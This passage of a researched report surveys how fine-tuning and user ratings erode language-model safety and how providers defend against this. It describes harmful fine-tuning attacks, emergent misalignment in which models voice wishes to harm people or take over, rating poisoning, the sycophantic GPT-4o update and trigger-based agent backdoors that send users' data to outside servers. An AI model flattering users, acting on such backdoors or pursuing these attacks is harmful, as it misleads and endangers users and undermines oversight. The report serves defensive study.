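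The researchers tested the idea on base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the team made each answer begin with a short refusal, the figure fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the wording. A few words of refusal were therefore enough to make a model without safety training look fairly safe. The team also compared the probabilities that the base and safety-trained models assigned to each token of harmful answers, and found the largest differences at the start.

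Fine-tuning on harmful examples mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answers. A safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the loss on those tokens is high and they cause the largest changes to the weights. In one run with 100 harmful examples, the share of Llama-2's answers that were harmful rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two training steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

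If this explanation is right, protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this by multiplying the training pressure on each token by a weight

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

Here rₜ is the token's probability in the model being trained, divided by its probability in the original model. The setting βₜ controls how strictly training limits change at that position. At the start rₜ is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once training has made a token ten times as probable, the weight is about 0.02 at positions two to five, where the team set βₜ to 2, and about 0.89 at later positions, where βₜ is 0.1.

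When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples with this restraint, it gave harmful answers to 4.6 per cent of requests, compared with 88.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. When it was fine-tuned on the conversation summaries, the rate was 3.2 per cent instead of 23.4. Its summaries were nearly as good as without the restraint, but its maths accuracy was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

This is good evidence because the team changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it, but it comes from 7-billion-parameter models in two families. Safety training can also be made deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which used three models, reports that preference tuning in stages suppressed harmful text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. However, when Qi, Panda and colleagues deepened Llama-2's safety training, the model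 lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on ordinary data but remained vulnerable to harmful examples.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer a compatible explanation that applies more to accidental damage. They compared the weight changes that would preserve refusals with those that would improve performance on a task. The safety changes lay in a small number of directions, and the task changes often pointed partly against them. Each training step on harmless data can therefore weaken the model's refusals a little more, which would explain why longer training does more harm. They took their measurements on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

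### When narrow training produces broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer with a security hole. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A control model trained on secure code did not.

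The headline rate of about 20 per cent misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked because they produced interesting behaviour, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is the fairer estimate.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found that it did not require training on code. They generated 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight subjects, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned when trained on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not when trained on correct ones. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.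 Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and reviewers are more likely to miss it.

In the same work, the team repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version became misaligned to a similar degree, so the removal of safety training cannot be the whole cause of emergent misalignment.

The effect took a good deal of bad data. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in files of 6,000 answers each. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was wrong. They caution that these shares are not a lower limit, since other kinds of poisoning need far less.

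Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening that character, along with its other habits. To look for evidence of this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. It became more active after training on bad data, and they could make the original GPT-4o misaligned by strengthening it. Weakening it in misaligned models suppressed their misconduct.

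Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by strengthening single features, and traced the features to pretraining documents about villains and domination. These interventions are solid evidence that the features can cause misalignment, but they do not explain why the same training affects some models and not others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of such broad generalisation as contested.

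Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They trained GPT-4o and twelve open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They tested the models by having them complete 240 sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about planning revenge with a gun.

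GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two runs with different random seeds. Three others did in only one run. Misalignment generally grew with model size, and the two models that became misaligned in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters.

Misalignment also came late in training. The researchers saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. OpenAI's service did not give customers the checkpoints this requires, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the size of each training step to 3 per cent of the default. That removed about three-quarters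 of the misalignment and reduced task performance by 2.3 per cent.

They conclude from this that emergent misalignment is preventable, but their own medical experiment is evidence against such a general claim. All twelve models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no early checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90 per cent of task performance. The test's design partly explains the result, because several of its categories concern human safety, which reckless medical advice violates directly.

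Other work from 2026 suggests that emergent misalignment is less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small properties of the training data changed the outcome. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but differences in answer length caused most of that effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied widely between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions would produce misaligned answers. A short list of test questions could therefore miss or exaggerate the misalignment.

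### Hardening the model beforehand

A provider can try to make safety training harder to undo before it receives any customer data. One method, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance. Another, Booster, simulates a harmful training step and adjusts the weights so that such a step has little effect. The provider applies either method only once and doesn't need to read customers' files.

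In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) look for weights in a flat region, where small changes barely reduce the loss on harmful examples. Harmful examples therefore change the weights little when fine-tuning begins. During fine-tuning, a second defence reduces the influence of examples that look harmful. The team notes that the initial hardening is fixed in advance and may not withstand long training or large training steps.

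The evidence for this kind of defence can be very thin. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine and Booster in Llama-2-7B and then attacked the model. The combination produced the least harmful text, but Booster alone kept the most refusals, at five out of ten prompts. The researchers ran each version once, and they rightly present the trade-off as a pattern they observed, not an established effect.

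Hardening may also do little to prevent accidental damage. Zhang, He and colleagues found that Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 15.4 per cent of requests after ordinary training on database queries, and to 14.6 per cent when it had first been hardened with Vaccine.

### Mixing in safety examples and restraining updates

The simplest defence during fine-tuning is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's file. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they added 100 of these safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the share of harmful answers fell from 91.8 to 23 per cent. Adding 500 safety examples to the general instructions reduced the rate from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better. The original model was still safer than the fine-tuned one in every case.

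More elaborate defences weaken as training continues. Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples under each of four earlier defences. With safety examples mixed in, the share of harmful answers rose from 25.4 per cent after five passes through the data to 64.7 per cent after twenty. With Lisa, a method that alternates between the customer's data and safety data, it rose from 12 to 55.8 per cent. Even with the best of the four, which came from the work on opening tokens, it rose from 4.6 to 26.4 per cent. Customers may be able to choose the number of passes, as on Google's service, so an attacker could get past a defence that holds for five passes by training for longer.

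Surgery is a method from 2026 that restrains harmful updates as they happen. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, base it on attention, the part of a model's calculation that determines how much each token draws on the others. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel. They often direct a large share of attention to one token, usually the first, known as the attention sink. For each head h, the researchers calculate the average attention αₕ that the other tokens give the sink, and compare two sets of text:

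dₕ = αₕ(harmful answers) − αₕ(refusals)

About half the heads have a positive dₕ. In one experiment the number of such heads rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the training data went from zero to a half. Surgery discourages this by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the customer's data + λ × average over all heads of max(0, dₕ)

Heads with a negative dₕ add nothing to the penalty. The setting λ weights the penalty relative to the customer's task. The provider needs its own collection of harmful requests, with both harmful answers and refusals, and every training step must process a batch of each alongside the customer's data.

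The team tested Surgery on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 14B. In their main comparison, each training file had 1,000 examples, of which up to 20 per cent were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 15.1 per cent of unseen malicious requests when the file had no harmful examples, and to 27.6 per cent when a tenth of the examples were harmful. With Surgery, the average percentage of unsafe answers was 5.46 points lower than with Lisa and between 7.54 and 11.42 points lower than with five other defences. Accuracy on the customer's task was comparable.

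Those gains are useful but modest. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful score was slightly lower with 15 per cent harmful data than with 10 per cent, so differences of a couple of points may be chance. The case for the mechanism is also weaker than that for opening tokens. A shift of 27 heads is small, and the researchers contradict themselves about their most direct test, which was switching heads off. They write in a summary that disabling the positive heads reduced harmful answers, but write the reverse in a sentence below it.

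### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also repair a model after fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* does this with only one safety example. Zhang, He and colleagues started with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They used a search procedure to pick the pair that best restored the original model's behaviour on harmful requests without disturbing what the model had learned from the customer's data. They then trained the damaged model on this example for ten passes, which took a minute or two.

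In one test, researchers trained three models on maths problems mixed with 100 harmful examples. If they used the full standard training set of 7,473 problems, about 1.3 per cent of the examples were harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, original model | After fine-tuning | After repair | Maths accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% | 84.7%, 84.7% |
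| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 97.0% | 17.3% | 51.2%, 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 96.4% | 10.0% | 80.3%, 80.2% |

The method also worked on GPT-4.1 after the model had been fine-tuned on database queries, although OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. Harmful answers fell from 12.4 per cent to zero, and the task score fell from 100 to 99.8. In this test the method repaired accidental damage, which is easier than undoing an attack.

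The researchers explain the result with the same geometry as *Understanding and Preserving Safety*, which several of them also worked on. If safety training depends on a few directions in the weights, and harmful training pushes the model almost exactly the opposite way, one well-chosen example may be enough to push it back.

All three repaired models in the table gave fewer harmful answers than they had before fine-tuning, so the repair did not simply restore the original models. Training on one refusal ten times may have made them more likely to refuse in general. A model could score well in maths and still have begun to refuse harmless questions about medicines or locks, so a provider would have to test for that separately.

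Repairs may also hide misalignment without removing it. Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the resulting model remained more likely to write insecure code, so they suggested that repair with unrelated data mainly suppresses the broader misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three methods in commercial use reduced misalignment overall, but particular cues in the prompt still triggered some of it, much like a backdoor.

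### How far the defences have been tested

The repair takes two minutes and barely reduces accuracy, but most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The repair was also tested on GPT-4.1, but on ordinary data. Emergent misalignment from insecure code appeared consistently only in models above about 200 billion parameters, far larger than those on which researchers have tried Surgery or the hardening methods.

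The defences also rank differently from one paper to the next. Zhang, He and colleagues found that constraining the opening tokens held harmful answers to 3.3 per cent, against 12 per cent for Lisa. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Lisa did better than that defence by about 4 points. Both results may be correct, because the first comparison used harmless database queries and the second used files with harmful examples. A provider would need to test both defences on its own models and its customers' kind of data before choosing between them.

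Almost all the attacks in these experiments were known in advance, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Someone who knew that a provider used Surgery could look for data that does damage without changing the attention pattern it monitors. The tests also mostly measure refusals. A model that refuses every test request could still recommend a bank robbery to someone who is short of money, or confidently give false answers. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases of lost truthfulness or broader misalignment, only five of which showed both.

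Finally, defences that work during or after training protect a model only if whoever runs the training applies them. The housing association has good reason to add safety examples and repair its model, but the fraudster can download an open model and skip both steps. The only remaining protection is then whatever hardening the developer did beforehand.

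## Shared models that learn from users' ratings

Unlike a custom model, a shared model trained on ratings serves everyone, so a bad batch of ratings can change the answers given to people who have never rated anything. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Someone who rates answers has less control over the training data than someone who uploads a training file, because the model writes the answers and the rater chooses only the question and the rating.

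### From a click to a change in weights

A click changes nothing until the provider's next round of preference tuning, which pools it with many others. During that training, the software compares the model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the ratings. In the methods that train directly on ratings, the reward for answer y to question x is the logarithm of a ratio:

r(x, y) = log [ p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ₀) ]

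Here θ is the weights being trained and θ₀ is the reference model's weights. The two start identical, so every answer begins with a reward of zero. If training raises the probability of an answer from 0.02 to 0.06, its reward becomes log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability falls to 0.01, the reward is about −0.7.

One such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only single ratings. Its loss for one rated answer is

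loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r(x, y) − z))

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply the loss responds to the reward, and z measures how far the model's answers in general have moved from the reference model's. For an approved answer, training lowers the loss by making the answer more probable; for a disapproved one, by making it less probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead, and raises the reward of the better one relative to the worse.

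The model uses the same weights for every question, so a rating of one answer also affects the answers to related questions. Providers depend on this, because no collection of ratings could cover everything people ask. Sharing weights also allows a malicious rating to affect other people's conversations.

A provider can instead train a reward model on the ratings and use its scores to train the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reactions in its Meta AI chatbot. Users gave a Love to about 0.1 per cent of messages. Meta collected a million answers, a tenth of them with a Love, and trained a model to predict which answers would get one. It then used those predictions, together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

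Because Loves are so rare, someone who gives one to every answer contributes as many as a thousand typical users who chat equally often.

### What one user can change

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a user could plant false claims or bad habits in a model through ratings alone. Their attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, so the model had to produce the unwanted content before the attacker could approve it. Zephyr-7B, the main model in the study, produced it in 68 per cent of attempts and Qwen 2.5 7B in 47 per cent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 did so in 43 per cent, although the researchers did not go on to train it.

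The main runs used 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. To find an upper bound on what preference tuning could achieve, the team first put the false answers directly into the training data, which no ordinary user can do. The trained model chose the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open answers. The results were lower and much more uneven for an attacker who could only prompt the model and rate its answers.

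| Planted content | Poisoned ratings | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | Rose from 5% to 51% in one version of the attack and 65% in another |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | Rose from 34% to 80.7% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Multiple choice | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
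| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open coding tasks | 60% |
| Invented animals and false news | 10 to 40% of 1,000 to 5,000 | Open questions | The model generally kept to its original answers |
| False claims, preliminary run | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open questions | 16% |

The multiple-choice results overstate the attack's strength. The questions about invented animals had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The score of 51 per cent therefore means that the model no longer preferred the true answer, and only the score of 65 per cent suggests that it came to prefer the false one. People also rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked what the invented animal was without offering options, the model seldom gave the planted fact.

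Insecure code did appear in open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training. The model had already been trained on plenty of code that skips a security check, and the ratings only had to make it produce such code more often. If this is right, a provider should worry more about careless coding, favouritism towards a brand, or flattery than about invented animals.

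There is little evidence that the attack works with other training methods. With DPO and the same 10 per cent of poisoned data, the researchers report 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open ones. They call these results comparable to KTO, but they are far below 51 or 65 per cent, and it is unclear from their wording whether the 11 per cent is a rate or an increase. They also tested the attack on simulated logs of users' ratings, not on a live service.

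### Scale and filtering at a real provider

A provider could reasonably object that it pools far more than 2,000 ratings and does not train on all of them. The study partly answers the first point. When the team mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 clean ones, the model still favoured the false news 73 per cent of the time, which agrees with the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share. But Meta's collection was a hundred times larger, and Hillel and colleagues did not test whether the pattern continues at that size. The 73 per cent figure also comes from multiple-choice questions, where the attack looks strongest.

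A reward model may be a bigger obstacle to poisoning than the volume of ratings. In Meta's system, Llama generates several answers to a question and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. A poisoned rating can raise the score of a false answer, but this has no effect if Llama never generates that answer for ordinary users.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how often a model must already produce a behaviour before poisoned ratings can reinforce it. The researchers tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. Their attacker had more power than a chatbot user, because it could write the answers as well as rank them, and it supplied 1 to 5 per cent of the preference data. The attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of subject, tone and dataset. From the pattern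 of successes, the researchers estimate that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably fail unless the language model already produced the wanted kind of mention in more than 5.3 per cent of its answers. The exact figure comes from one model with 11 billion parameters but, like the coding result, it suggests that ratings work best on what a model already tends to do.

Filtering is harder to judge. Hillel and colleagues tested no filters, though a filter might well catch their attack because its prompts don't look like ordinary questions. Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users usually dislike being refused. Han and colleagues tried to remove such ratings with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. In the end they did no major filtering, kept the adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety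 score to counteract them.

Baumgärtner's poisoned answers closely resembled the clean ones, so the researchers considered them hard to detect. The poisoned reward models judged ordinary answers as accurately as clean models did (about 72 per cent on one of the two datasets), so a provider that checked only this accuracy would have missed the poisoning.

So the study shows a weakness in the method, especially for habits the model already has, but it does not show that one person could change ChatGPT or Meta AI. The best-documented failure of a large shared model trained on ratings did not involve an attacker.

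### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

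Suppose someone plans to spend their savings on a shop that sells only hand-painted kettles. A cautious answer might score 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.3 on predicted user approval, while an enthusiastic one might score 0.6 and 0.7. (All four numbers are invented.) If approval counts for a fifth as much as the existing signals, the cautious answer scores higher overall, 0.86 to 0.74. If it counts for four-fifths as much, the enthusiastic answer scores higher, 1.16 to 1.04. A provider that gives approval too much weight can therefore favor the enthusiastic answer even if every user rates honestly.

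According to OpenAI, the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) attributed the problem to the thumbs buttons, which goes further than OpenAI does. OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes.

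Meta's experiment isolates the effect of ratings. Han and colleagues trained three versions of their model that differed only in the weight of the Love score, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

| Weight of the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
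|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a Love at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight started saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Both Love-trained versions also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is the same kind of failure as OpenAI's, but milder and with a clearer cause.

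OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

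Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times investigated the episode later that year, in an article also published as Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the newspaper found that the team responsible for the model's tone had called this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because people in the trial came back to ChatGPT more often. On either account, OpenAI gave a favourable measurement more weight than a human judgement that turned out to be right.

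By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm because it didn't require changing the model's weights, but the underlying problem was in the weights. On Monday, OpenAI started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours so that the service would stay stable.

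### Microsoft's Tay

People have worried about chatbots learning from the public since at least March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay on Twitter. Tay was an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist and abusive. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the company blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

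It is uncertain whether the attack on Microsoft's Tay chatbot changed the model, though many retellings treat it as data poisoning. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, and a case study in the Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page* states that Tay trained on its conversations. But Microsoft never explained how the attack worked, according to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*. Users could get Tay to repeat phrases on request, and many people believed that it also learned them. Repeating a phrase requires no training, so some of the worst tweets may have appeared without any change to the model's weights. The attack came through conversation rather than ratings, so Tay is not part of the history of preference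 tuning.

### Controls on ratings

The simplest control is for the provider to limit how many ratings it uses from each account. If it counted at most ten per account in each round of training, an attacker would need twenty accounts to supply the 200 poisoned ratings in the MIT team's main runs. The limit would also reduce the influence of people who rate everything. None of the studies discussed here tested such a limit, and its effectiveness depends on how well the provider can stop people from opening extra accounts. It would have made little difference to the GPT-4o update, because that problem came from what a great many users liked.

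A second control is to judge how reliable each user is. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users, half of them honest and half trolls. To find the trolls, the team trained the classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the labels in the rest, and checked where users' labels differed from the predictions. They could then discard single labels that looked wrong, all the labels from a user whose labels differed too often, or both.

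| Behaviour of the trolls | Error with no filtering | Removing suspicious labels | Removing suspicious users | Removing both | Removing every bad label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Submit only disguised unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

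The last column is an ideal that no provider could reach, because it requires knowing which labels are bad. Removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels came fairly close to this ideal against most trolls, but it also discarded a lot of good data. When the trolls reversed most labels, only 54 per cent of the examples it removed were bad.

All three filters made the classifier worse against the trolls in the last row. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because no honest user had labelled similar messages correctly, so the classifier had no correct labels to learn from. Someone who plants a claim about an obscure subject might benefit in the same way, since hardly anyone else will have rated answers about it.

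Ju's team also applied a softer version of the method to 527 messages from users of BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Again, considering a user's other messages helped identify the bad ones. These experiments used a 128-million-parameter classifier trained on about 200 messages, so they support the idea of judging users but don't show how well it would work in preference tuning.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested weighting by trust on a related problem, false entries in the stored notes that an AI agent consults. Adding 360 false entries, 1.2 per cent of the total, reduced accuracy from 85 to 30 per cent, and a filter that examined the content of each entry rejected none of them. Giving less weight to untrusted sources raised accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent. However, the false entries were correctly labelled "untrusted" from the start, and a provider has no such label for a thumbs-up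 from a new account.

Providers can also keep a second reward model that is never trained on users' ratings. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank answers from their poisoned language model, it selected few of the planted answers until those made up most of the language model's output. The team only re-ranked finished answers and did not train a model this way, so the safeguard is partly tested.

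Developers can also wait before using ratings, which gives staff time to notice a sudden burst of them or close fake accounts. None of these studies tested a delay. It would help most against a rushed, coordinated campaign like the one Microsoft described, and would do little about sincere ratings that reward flattery.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That will help only if long-term satisfaction measures something other than approval. At Meta, users who gave more Loves on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. If the New York Times account is right, the sycophantic GPT-4o also did well on return visits.

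The remaining control is to check each new model against the previous one for drift, meaning gradual or unintended changes in behaviour. Meta's reward model is good at predicting changes in how much users like a chatbot. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Loves from real users. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases that people would like less, but only alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Used alone, the score would favour a flattering model.

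General ability tests cannot replace drift tests. In the MIT experiments, scores on a short exam covering many subjects barely changed while the models learned false claims and insecure coding habits. A drift test has to measure the behaviour that ratings are likely to distort. Counting goodbyes and follow-up questions would have exposed the change in Meta's model, and testing GPT-4o on a set of bad business plans might have exposed the change in that model.

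OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to let concerns about the model's behaviour block a launch even when users react well. Its statement does not specify how much sycophancy would block a launch.

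## Screening uploaded data and testing the trained model

Suppose the housing association uploads 5,000 tenants' emails to a fine-tuning service, each paired with the category a clerk gave it. The provider can check the file before training, watch the loss during training, test the finished model and monitor how people use it. Each check relies on a different signal, and each can block a legitimate fine-tuning job.

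### Format and duplicates

The first check is of the file's format. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires a file with one complete record per line and at least ten lines, which a program can test without interpreting the text. This check catches broken exports and missing answers, and a false alarm delays the customer by a few minutes.

Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical records have identical hashes (short fingerprints computed from their contents). Near-duplicates need a looser comparison. One common method breaks each record into short sequences of words and compares the two sets, A and B:

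similarity = (sequences in both A and B) / (sequences in either)

Two emails that share 40 of 50 sequences have a similarity of 0.8. The number of poisoned examples often matters more than their proportion of the data, so removing 45 copies of a bad record may do more good than adding thousands of clean ones. A near-duplicate check misses bad records that differ from one another. It can also remove useful evidence. If fifty tenants report the same broken lift in nearly the same words, a model trained on only one of their emails learns less about a common problem.

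### The content classifier

Microsoft uses a content classifier, a model that scores text for harmful material, to screen data that customers upload to fine-tune OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. The edition of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covering GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini describes a check for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the harm exceeds a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and isn't charged. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft may have revised the details for newer models.

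This screening would probably stop a fraudster who uploaded violent instructions. Insecure code and bad car maintenance advice fall outside the four categories, but training on either has caused emergent misalignment in experiments. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that researchers have also got harmful fine-tuning past content screening.

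False alarms can prevent a customer from using the most important part of a dataset. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft's support forum about a job that failed because of violent examples. Her organisation was building a classifier that needed them, but its permission to adjust the filters on deployed models did not cover training. The housing association could have the same problem with emails in which tenants report assaults or threaten to harm themselves, which are the messages it most needs to sort correctly.

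The reason for a rejection can also be unclear. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe even though the company's public moderation model flagged nothing in it. This is one user's account, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured how well four ready-made classifiers, or guardrail models, find poisoned records in training data for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The records showed an agent browsing websites or serving a shop's customers. The poisoned ones taught it to send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared.

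| Guardrail model | Web: poisoned records caught | Web: clean records flagged | Shop: poisoned records caught | Shop: clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean records more often than poisoned ones. It reacted to addresses and card numbers, which appear in any shop's records and in many tenants' emails.

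In a second experiment, the attacker could not alter the dataset directly but had tampered with websites and tools that a "teacher" agent used while generating it. AprielGuard caught 69.3 per cent of the poisoned web records and flagged no clean ones, by far the best result. It still missed at least 370 of the 1,242 poisoned records, and in the first experiment 225 had been enough for the web backdoor to begin working. The best detection rate on the shop data was 20.8 per cent, which left 158 of the 200 poisoned records in place, although 100 had been enough for a 97 per cent success rate.

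Companies built these guardrails to find harmful content, and a request to an outside server contains none. A classifier trained to find poisoned records might do better, but Boisvert and colleagues did not test one.

### Anomaly detection

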